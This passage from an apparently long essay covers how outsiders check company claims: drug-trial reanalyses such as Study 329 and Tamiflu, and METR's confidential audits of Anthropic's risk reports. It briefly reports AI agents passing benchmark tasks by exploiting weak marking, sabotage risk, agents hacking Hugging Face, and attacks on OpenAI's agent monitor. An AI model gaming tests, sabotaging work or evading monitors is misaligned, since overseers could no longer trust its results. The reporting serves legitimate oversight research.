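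The Sakana case also shows that a false finding can pass a replication more often than the 5% of the time assumed in the arithmetic at the start of this section. Anyone who had rerun Sakana's kernels through Sakana's own testing code would have got the same false speeds. Public benchmarks can have the same problem. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for AI agents and found that leading models could pass 323 of them, about 16%, by exploiting weak marking. If a company and an outside tester both use such a benchmark, they may get closely matching scores that are both too high. A second test is more informative if it uses different questions or a different way of marking them.

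Outside researchers sometimes have to wait even to run a black-box test. When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, it reported that the model had matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a cybersecurity benchmark. Only a small group of early testers had access then, according to *Google Is Already Having Problems With Its Latest AI Model* (Wright, 2026). Other researchers could not check the score until Google gave them access, and by then they might be testing a different version, as Epoch was with o3.

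## Reanalysing a company's own records: cases from medicine and toxicology

Replication is often a poor way to check a drug trial. A second trial takes years, and an ethics committee is unlikely to let researchers give several hundred more teenagers a drug suspected of making them suicidal. The alternative is to reanalyse the records of the first trial, which the company usually holds.

Those records come in layers. Doctors write down what happened to each patient in a **case report form**. Staff copy the entries into data tables, and from the tables the company writes a **clinical study report**, a document for regulators that contains the trial's plan and detailed results and can run to thousands of pages. The journal article might be ten pages long. Errors and omissions can enter at every step, so a reanalysis can find more if the company opens the lower layers. (In AI testing, the lowest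 layer would be the transcripts of single test runs, and the system card would be the article.)

Companies seldom hand these records over unasked. In the best-documented cases, it took a legal settlement, a public campaign, an intermediary or a lawsuit.

### Legal settlement: Study 329

In the 1990s SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested its antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil or Seroxat, on adolescents with major depression. The trial, Study 329, randomly assigned 275 of them to eight weeks of paroxetine, the older drug imipramine, or a placebo. In 2001 Martin Keller of Brown University and his co-authors reported in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry* that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective". In *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment*, Doshi (2015) contrasted this phrase with the journal's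 later silence.

Careful readers could already see part of the problem. The trial's plan named two main measures: the fall in a patient's score on a 52-point depression scale, and the share of patients who improved enough to count as responders. In a 2003 letter to the journal, quoted by 1boringoldman in *the lesson of Study 329*, Jon Jureidini and Anne Tonkin pointed out that paroxetine had not done significantly better than the placebo on either measure. The favourable results came from four measures that were not in the plan.

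Readers could not see the records of harm. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported data on paroxetine in children. GSK settled within months and agreed to post trial results online. In *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (2014), Sugarman, Loree and colleagues used those postings to analyse a complete set of the company's paroxetine trials. The study report for Study 329 eventually went online too, but the case report forms did not.

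In June 2013, researchers from an initiative called Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials asked GSK whether it would publish a corrected account of the trial. The initiative gives a company the first chance to correct a misreported trial, and corrects it independently if the company does not. GSK declined, saying that the article "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors". After long negotiation, it let the researchers see the case report forms, about 77,000 pages with the patients' names removed.

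The terms of access made the patients' forms much less useful. The team had to submit its analysis plan to GSK for approval, then view the forms through a remote desktop, one page at a time, without being able to print or annotate them. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, called the interface "the periscope". They needed about 1,000 hours to check the forms of 93 of the 275 patients, concentrating on those who had dropped out or become suicidal. At that rate, checking all 275 would have taken nearly 3,000 hours. At least 1,000 pages were missing from the forms they checked.

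The team's findings on benefit matched what the 2003 letter had described. Depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on the placebo. This 1.6-point difference could have been due to chance, and it was below the 4 points that the trial's designers had set in advance as the minimum that would matter clinically. The team's figures also matched those in the company's own study report, so the case report forms weren't needed to establish that the drug had failed on its main measures.

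The counts of patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour changed more:

| Source of the count | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The difference arose partly because the company had mostly filed these events under "emotional lability", a label that could also cover mood swings. The team recoded the events from the doctors' original wording, without knowing which drug each patient had taken. It also counted events while patients were coming off the drug.

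If paroxetine made no difference, chance would produce a gap with the placebo at least as large as the article's 5 to 1 about one time in five, and one at least as large as 11 to 2 about one time in fifty. Le Noury and colleagues ran no significance tests on harms because the trial was not designed for them, and they acknowledged that coding three ambiguous patients differently would change the numbers. Two members of the team had also worked for plaintiffs suing drug companies, including GSK. But the team posted its coding for anyone to check, and the article's count was lower than even the company's.

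The team found 159 adverse events in the case report forms it checked for 31 paroxetine patients. The company's listings for those patients included only 136, because staff had failed to copy the other 23 from the forms.

None of this led the journal to act. Jureidini had been pressing for a retraction for years, and *Retract That Seroxat?* (Neuroskeptic, 2011) described his campaign as unsuccessful so far. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting paroxetine for adolescents, and prosecutors alleged that the company had helped prepare a misleading article about the trial. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that documents released in litigation showed a medical communications company had drafted the article. The article's authors have denied that it was ghostwritten.

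The article got its first notice, an expression of concern, on 30 September 2025, 24 years after publication. The notice cited unspecified "concerns that have been raised", according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil "Study 329" earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). Seven weeks earlier, George Murgatroyd, a lawyer who had represented the families of children who killed themselves after taking Paxil, had sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier, to force a retraction. He and Jureidini think the lawsuit prompted the notice, which fits the timing, but the journal would not comment.

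In March 2026 the Superior Court of the District of Columbia (2026) dismissed the suit. The judge found that Murgatroyd had bought the article to write a book, rather than to test it on the public's behalf, and that a journal article was not a consumer good under the law he had sued under. Murgatroyd can file again on a different legal basis. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reported that the expression of concern remained in place and the journal had not finished its review.

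### Public pressure and regulators' files: Tamiflu

Governments stockpiled Roche's flu drug oseltamivir, sold as Tamiflu, and Britain alone spent more than £400 million. Shortening each case of flu by less than a day would hardly justify that spending, so the argument for stockpiling depended on the claim that Tamiflu also prevented pneumonia and hospital admissions.

Much of the support for that claim came from a 2003 article in *Archives of Internal Medicine* by Laurent Kaiser, Frederick Hayden and four Roche employees. They pooled ten Roche trials and looked at patients with confirmed influenza. Of those on placebo, 1.7% went into hospital, compared with 0.7% of those on Tamiflu. Only two of the ten trials had appeared in full in journals.

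Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, had relied on the pooled article in its review of flu drugs. In July 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out to Cochrane that nobody could check eight of the ten trials. Tom Jefferson, who led the review, asked Kaiser and Hayden for the data, and they referred him to Roche. Roche offered access on condition that the reviewers sign a confidentiality agreement and keep the agreement itself secret. The reviewers refused, and in December 2009 they published an update without the eight trials, concluding that there was too little evidence to say whether Tamiflu prevented complications.

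Roche then publicly promised to release the full study reports, but it sent only the first part of each. The Cochrane reviewers turned to the European Medicines Agency, which held some of the same documents and had only recently begun to release such files. Two Danish researchers had asked the agency for study reports on diet pills in 2007. It refused, citing commercial confidentiality, and the European Ombudsman found against it in 2010. In 2011 the agency gave the Cochrane reviewers about 25,000 pages on Tamiflu, though it did not hold the complete reports.

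*The BMJ* backed the requests for the study reports and in 2012 began publishing the correspondence with Roche. In 2013, four years after the first request, the company handed over 77 reports, with some redactions but no confidentiality agreement.

The resulting Cochrane review, by Jefferson, Mark Jones, Peter Doshi and colleagues (2014), covered 20 Tamiflu trials with 9,623 participants. In adults the drug shortened symptoms from 7 days to 6.3. It had no detectable effect on hospital admissions. It seemed to reduce pneumonia, but this finding rested largely on unconfirmed diagnoses, and the effect was not statistically significant in the trials that used a detailed diagnostic form. For every 22 adults treated, one extra person vomited.

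Roche rejected the conclusions and objected that the reviewers had analysed only 20 of its 77 trials. Joanna Dobson and colleagues (2015) made a more substantial challenge. Roche funded their work through a grant to a research foundation. They had individual patients' data from nine trials and again found fewer hospital admissions among people with confirmed flu who took oseltamivir, 0.6% against 1.7% on placebo.

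The two teams disagreed about whom to count. Cochrane counted everyone who entered a trial, because a doctor prescribing the drug often doesn't know whether a patient has flu. It also suspected that Tamiflu interferes with the antibody response used to confirm an infection, which would make the confirmed patients in the two groups no longer comparable. Dobson's team replied, reasonably, that a flu drug cannot help people who don't have flu. In 2023 Hanula and colleagues pooled 15 trials, counted only patients with confirmed infection, and still found no significant reduction in hospital admissions. Few patients in these trials were admitted, so a modest benefit remains possible, but the original claim of a 59% reduction looks much too high. The 2003 article has not been retracted.

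The dispute helped to change what regulators publish. In 2014 the European Medicines Agency adopted a policy of publishing the study reports that companies submit with new applications, and the first appeared in 2016. The agency paused most publication between 2018 and 2023, while it moved from London to Amsterdam and then dealt with the pandemic. Health Canada began a similar scheme in 2019. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes its own reviewers' assessments but does not routinely release the companies' reports. The European and Canadian policies would let outsiders catch a switch of main measures like the one in Study 329, but would not reveal events that staff never copied from the case report forms, because neither scheme publishes the forms.

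### Voluntary release through an intermediary: Infuse

Infuse, made by the device company Medtronic, contains a genetically engineered protein that makes bone grow. Surgeons use it to fuse vertebrae without taking a bone graft from the patient's hip. Thirteen industry-sponsored articles described 780 patients who had received the protein and attributed no adverse events to it. In June 2011 Eugene Carragee and two colleagues compared these articles with FDA documents and other studies. They estimated that complications were 10 to 50 times as common as the articles had suggested.

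Medtronic responded within two months by giving Yale University $2.5 million for an independent review. Under the Yale Open Data Access (YODA) project, the company handed over individual patients' data from its trials, including unpublished trials. Yale chose two teams, at Oregon Health & Science University and the University of York, which analysed the data independently of each other. Medtronic could not choose the reviewers or block publication.

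Both teams reported in June 2013. Mark Simmonds and colleagues at York found that the protein made successful fusion about 12% more likely than a hip graft did, but that the improvement in disability, 3.5 points on a 100-point scale, was too small for most patients to notice. Rongwei Fu and colleagues in Oregon found no consistent advantage over bone grafts. They also concluded that the early articles had misrepresented the product through selective reporting, duplicate publication and underreporting of harms.

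The teams differed most on cancer. Oregon estimated that the protein multiplied the risk by about three and a half, with a margin of error from two to six. York estimated that it doubled the risk, but with a margin of error from a slight reduction to more than a fourfold increase. Both analyses had few cancer cases, so choices about what to include had a large effect. If Yale had hired only one team, readers would have seen one estimate and had little idea how much it depended on such choices.

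A US Senate committee that investigated the origins of the early articles reported in 2012 that Medtronic had paid their authors about $210 million over 15 years, mostly in royalties and consulting fees, and that company employees had helped edit the articles without readers being told. In one case, an employee had advised against publishing a full list of adverse events. Medtronic denied improperly influencing the authors and said in 2013 that the two reviews supported the product's approved uses. No journal appears to have retracted any of the 13 publications.

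The arrangement continued after the case, and in 2014 the drug company Johnson & Johnson agreed to let the YODA project decide which outside researchers could use its trial data.

### Litigation: the glyphosate review

In 2000, *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a long review of the safety of glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. The named authors, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, did not work for Monsanto. They concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans, and their review became one of the most cited articles on the subject.

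The 2000 review of Roundup's safety did not disclose who had really written it. In 2017, lawyers for people who blamed Roundup for their cancer obtained Monsanto's internal emails, which became public through the court case. In a 2015 email, Monsanto scientist William Heydens proposed saving money on a new article by having company staff write it while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that the company had handled the 2000 review this way. In an email sent soon after the review appeared, a colleague thanked seven employees for three years of work that included "writing" and "relationship building with the papers' authors". The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) quotes her plan to use the review "in the defense of Roundup" worldwide.

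Nothing happened to the review for eight years. Alexander Kaurov, a doctoral student at Victoria University of Wellington, and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, found that researchers and policy documents had continued to cite it uncritically. On 25 July 2025 they asked the journal to retract it. Martin van den Berg, the editor who handled the request, investigated for a month, and the retraction appeared in November. He told Retraction Watch, in *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025), that this was the first complaint he had received and that the retraction "could have been done as early as 2017".

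Van den Berg's main reason was that Monsanto employees had apparently helped write the review without being named as authors. He also objected that its conclusion on cancer relied entirely on Monsanto's unpublished studies. Nestle (2026) lists another concern from the notice, that Monsanto may have paid the authors without their disclosing it. Williams, the only author still alive, did not reply to the journal. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, maintains that the acknowledgements adequately described Monsanto's role. In them, the authors thanked Monsanto scientists for "significant contributions" to the exposure assessments and for discussions, but did not say that Monsanto staff had drafted any of the text.

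No one had reanalysed any data. The emails are strong evidence about who wrote the review, but they do not show whether glyphosate causes cancer, and van den Berg took no position on that. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015, while the US Environmental Protection Agency and its European counterparts have concluded that it is unlikely to cause cancer.

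Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, demanded that the journal reverse the retraction. The editorial has 66 authors, ten of whom disclosed employment, consulting or legal work connected to glyphosate. They argue that van den Berg identified no scientific error. They say that the studies missing from the review belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so Monsanto could not have supplied them, and that the review disclosed the omission. They also point to an inquiry by Williams's college that found no evidence of ghostwriting, and to later assessments that included the missing studies and reached the same conclusion about cancer.

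The last argument is the best one, but the editorial supports it with some poor examples. It singles out a 2015 review whose lead author also signed the editorial and whose co-authors included a Monsanto employee. It also cites a 2016 report by "independent" expert panels, which the journal corrected in 2018 because the authors had not fully disclosed Monsanto's involvement. The regulators' assessments are better support because regulators can examine the underlying studies. These assessments make it more likely that the retracted conclusion was right, but they do not resolve the complaint about authorship, since readers had trusted the retracted review partly because it seemed to come from outsiders.

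People also disagree about how much harm the hidden authorship did. Kaurov told the Science Media Centre, in *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, that what looked like neutral science had guided regulators worldwide. The EPA says it never relied on the review, and the European Food Safety Authority said in 2017 that ghostwriting would not have changed its assessment.

### What access cost and why the articles stayed

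| Case | Article published | Outsiders see the key records | New findings | Latest status of the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 329 | 2001 | 2013–14 | 2015 | Expression of concern, 2025 |
| Tamiflu | 2003 | 2011–13 | 2014 | Not retracted |
| Infuse | from 2002 | 2011–13 | 2013 | No known retractions |
| Glyphosate | 2000 | 2017 | None about safety | Retracted, 2025 |

The Infuse review was the fastest, taking about two years from Medtronic's offer to publication, and the only one the company paid for. The Study 329 team had no funding. It exchanged more than 250,000 words of email over two years and spent much of its effort on the remote desktop rather than the science. Getting the glyphosate emails took mass litigation, which lawyers will finance only when the possible damages are very large.

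Because access is expensive, outsiders have mostly sought it when they already had strong reasons for suspicion. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how often hidden records would overturn the findings of an ordinary trial. Shanil Ebrahim and colleagues (2014) found only 37 published reanalyses of randomised trials, of which 13 reached a different conclusion from the original. Entirely independent teams did only five of the 37. The proportion that disagreed is high, but researchers rarely publish a reanalysis that merely confirms the original.

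The only retraction came in the case with no new safety findings, while articles whose conclusions were contradicted by the underlying data were not retracted. One explanation is that an email about ghostwriting raises a simple question of conduct for an editor, whereas a reanalysis involves judgements about coding and statistics that the original authors can dispute indefinitely. Another is that a new review replaces the old article, so people see little need to correct or retract it. After 2014, doctors deciding whether to prescribe Tamiflu could consult the Cochrane review. By the time of the Study 329 reanalysis, the FDA had been warning about paroxetine in young people for more than a decade, and *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?* in Psychiatric News predicted little change in prescribing.

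Neither explanation covers everything. Elsevier publishes both the journal that retracted the glyphosate review within months of a formal request and the one that published Study 329 and resisted complaints about it for more than 20 years. The difference probably had a good deal to do with the individual editors and who owned each journal. The psychiatric journal belongs to a professional academy, and Study 329's authors were prominent members of the profession.

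The companies mostly defended the articles without disputing the new counts. GSK cited its authors' sincerity, Medtronic its product's approved uses, and Bayer the acknowledgements. The academics named on the articles often could not or did not help. Kaiser and Hayden did not have the data for their own pooled analysis, and Keller and Williams did not answer Retraction Watch's questions. Only Roche backed a rival analysis of patient data, which narrowed the dispute to a question that other researchers could test.

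## Auditing a report under confidentiality

The researchers who reopened Study 329 and the Tamiflu trials needed years to get the records, but could then publish most of what they found. In an audit, the company opens its records willingly, sometimes before it publishes anything. The auditor agrees to keep part of what it sees secret, so readers get the auditor's judgement in place of that evidence.

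The value of the auditor's judgement depends on the terms of the audit. These set which claims the auditor examines and how much access the auditor gets, which can range from one document to a desk in the company's office. They also determine whether the company can veto publication or only redact confidential passages, and whether the auditor may tell readers that the company redacted something and whether a conclusion depends on it. If the auditor cannot disclose redactions, readers may think they have seen the whole case.

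Most public experience with such terms in AI comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in assessing risk, and they have given it free access to models. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its largest audit so far, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

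### The sabotage reports

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) was its first review of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and contribute to a later catastrophe. METR used both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could compare what the public would see with what Anthropic had written. METR acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

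For the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. METR reviewed the text Anthropic had published on 11 February and, separately, a revised draft that METR received on 3 March. METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to update the public text to match that draft, and listed the differences between its two reviews in an appendix.

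Auditors usually show a company their criticisms before publishing them, and the company may then fix the text. Publishing reviews of both the original and the revised text matters for correction, because readers who relied on the original would otherwise never learn what was wrong with it.

### February 2026: a survey of 16 people

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 also argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, because the model could not easily replace even an entry-level researcher at Anthropic and so could not automate a whole field. Most of the company's tests for this had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

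The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported the result in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes how Anthropic arrived at that sentence. Five of the 16 had at first given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In correspondence with METR, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never gone back and answered the question. The company had decided that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer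 as a "no".

An outsider could not have found this error. The system card for Opus 4.6 mentioned the five initial answers, but only the correspondence showed that one follow-up had produced no answer. METR proposed a more accurate sentence, stating that fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer.

The survey would have been weak evidence even with a sixteenth "no". If Anthropic had picked the 16 at random, and a share *p* of all its researchers would have said "yes", the chance of all 16 saying "no" would be (1 − *p*)¹⁶. This falls to 5% when *p* is 17%, so zero out of 16 is compatible with about one researcher in six saying "yes". With 15 answers, the limit is 18%. These figures also leave out the first round, when the count was five out of 16.

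The survey's "no" answers were also weak evidence. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so if every participant had thought there was a 40% chance, the survey would still have recorded nobody as believing the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in a percentage.

METR had further complaints about the survey's design. Anthropic told staff in the introduction that it would use their answers to decide whether the model belonged in a higher risk category. In the table with the key question, it described the capabilities as ones "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and they might have felt some pressure to back down. METR found no sign of strong pressure, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

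METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a scientific field. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had only the evidence in Anthropic's report. The conclusion was probably right, but the report's argument for it was inadequate. A journal editor might well have asked for a correction to the sentence about the survey and left the conclusion alone.

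As with the sabotage report, METR wrote two reviews. It dropped the complaint about the missing answer from the second because it assumed Anthropic would fix the sentence. METR advised readers to use the first.

### August 2026: "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next risk report appeared in mid-August. By then the main question about automated research was how much AI had already sped up Anthropic's own work. In the public version, Anthropic said that research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) told investors that the work was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

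A factor of two mattered because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules, has a threshold at about that level. The threshold has two conditions, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI doing the research rather than from growth in computing power or some other input.

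Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the August report, which METR read, was less definite than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just under two, and the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

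In Anthropic's defence, the public sentence matched its best guess of 1.97, which was below the threshold of two. But readers would have thought that Anthropic was confident of being below the threshold, which it was not, and the public text contained no inconsistency that could have alerted them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly twelve weeks after Anthropic's report.

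On the same day, METR published a much larger study of how fast Anthropic was progressing. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, holding about fifteen interviews and examining test scores for unreleased models, training metrics, headcount and computing power. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

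METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions". Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. A table lists the kinds of evidence METR could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that the evidence METR could not discuss included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

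The remaining evidence supports a weaker conclusion than METR's. It consists mainly of an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. A reader with only this evidence could be fairly sure that progress had sped up, but not that it had doubled.

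The cause of the acceleration is even harder to check. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but the public saw little of the reasoning behind that guess. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Cotra, who works at METR but was not on the project, writes that her colleagues' reasons for crediting AI "have been redacted", so she also had to take this part on trust.

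Anthropic had told investors, in the filing for its stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argued on 6 November that METR's findings showed the company had already met it. Anthropic stated in an amended filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

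The policy allows the company to rely on expectations, so this was a legitimate basis. Relying on them also let Anthropic accept that it had met the threshold without conceding that the August sentence was misleading or that METR had measured the current pace correctly. Expectations are even harder for outsiders to check than observations. Anthropic had shown METR forecasts for a future model, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but METR could not describe them.

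### How the terms compare

A different METR team reviewed another section of the August report, on misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

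METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study, assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models and read the models' step-by-step reasoning. METR then wrote each company a private report. Each company approved which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control over METR's conclusions.

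| METR's work | What METR saw | What the company could do | What it redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| February risk report, automated research | Private supplement, answers to questions | Veto or redact | Nothing |
| Four-company study | Internal models, non-public evidence | Withhold its non-public evidence | Nothing important, except where noted |
| August risk report, misalignment | Internal version of the report | Veto or redact | Nothing |
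| Study of Anthropic's acceleration | Internal data, interviews | Redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence |

Anthropic redacted nothing in a review where it had the power to veto. It redacted most of the key evidence in another, where METR reported only a right to redact, probably because METR had seen far more worth hiding. A review may have no redactions simply because the auditor saw few secrets, so readers can learn little from the absence of redactions unless they also know what the auditor had access to.

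In its review of the February report, METR said it wanted to move away from veto rights and let companies review its work only for redactions. Its newest arrangement moves in that direction. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The six team members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that it can still require some redactions.

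Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, cautioned that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can also request an outside review of a risk report, but had not requested one for the August report when Mowshowitz covered it in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

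OpenAI has given METR access for narrower reviews. Before releasing GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" of METR's questions about the model and the testing. OpenAI had some details of the checklist redacted from the published evaluation, along with longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. When a reader asked, Lucas Sato of METR listed these redactions and said that none of them affected the conclusions. Such a list places almost no burden on the company, and readers can use it to see roughly where the gaps are.

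In 2026 the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR had not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. An auditor who leaves before a fault is repaired can't confirm that the repair worked.

### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. AAL-2 and AAL-3 require progressively deeper access and more independent checking. AAL-4 is continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all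 developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It treats AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet achievable.

METR's review of the February report fits AAL-1 fairly well, since it covered one model and one threat and relied on documents and answers that Anthropic chose to provide. The misalignment review is hard to place even at that level, because it drew only on the report under review. The acceleration study had some features of AAL-2, including eleven weeks of work, interviews and a good deal of raw internal data. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. The embedded team may get further if it can look at things Anthropic has not thought to show it. None of these audits could reliably have caught a company determined to lie.

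### Objections to auditing in private

METR itself objected in November that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". A few weeks earlier, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had made a general case against such reliance. It accepts that outsiders must trust auditors not to lie, but argues that outsiders should be able to read the evidence and disagree, rather than having to trust auditors' judgement on difficult scientific questions.

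She expects three benefits from publishing it. Companies could copy each other's safety methods, which they mostly learn about from public documents because private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, could join the argument about standards. And everyone could judge whether an auditor was careful, lazy or too friendly to the company, which a verdict alone doesn't show. She admits that complete openness is impossible. When METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, it published a description of the methods but left out the team's prompts and code.

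Anthropic replies that some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. This argument is serious for the acceleration study, because an account of how AI speeds up AI research is close to a set of instructions, and faster rivals would make the risk worse. It is much weaker for material like the February survey, where the full list of questions and anonymous answers would have helped no competitor. Anthropic also decides which passages fall into these categories, and it benefits if embarrassing ones are withheld.

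Auditors also depend on honest answers. METR could correct the February survey only because Anthropic told it about the missing reply. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that OpenAI's checklist answers in the GPT-5 evaluation increased METR's confidence that its test results were not misleading. Those answers, however, came from the company being assessed. Deeper access reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it. A team that can search internal records and talk to many employees will catch some false answers, and a company that knows this has more reason to be truthful. The February case is mildly reassuring because Anthropic volunteered a fact that made its own report look worse.

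The hardest objection to answer is that the company can end the arrangement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, that METR has too few staff, and that it is too close to the people it examines. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would have to step aside if it followed accountants' independence rules.

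Some facts from the acceleration study support him. One team member discussed a job with Anthropic before or during the work, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this conflict, and a colleague who did not share it reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally, but an embedded team that works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's machines does depend on it operationally.

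The best evidence of METR's independence is its record. It found the February report's evidence inadequate while Anthropic held a veto, and it found the August wording less informative than the private estimate. Anthropic let both findings appear, though they were unfavorable to the company. Still, readers cannot see criticisms that an auditor softened or never pursued, so a good record is only moderate evidence of independence. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress obtain the unredacted study, which would at least give the evidence to someone Anthropic cannot dismiss.

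### Checking a claim while the method stays secret

Many of these objections concern judgements, such as METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. A narrower claim, such as a test score, needs less trust, and a company can let others check it without disclosing the method.

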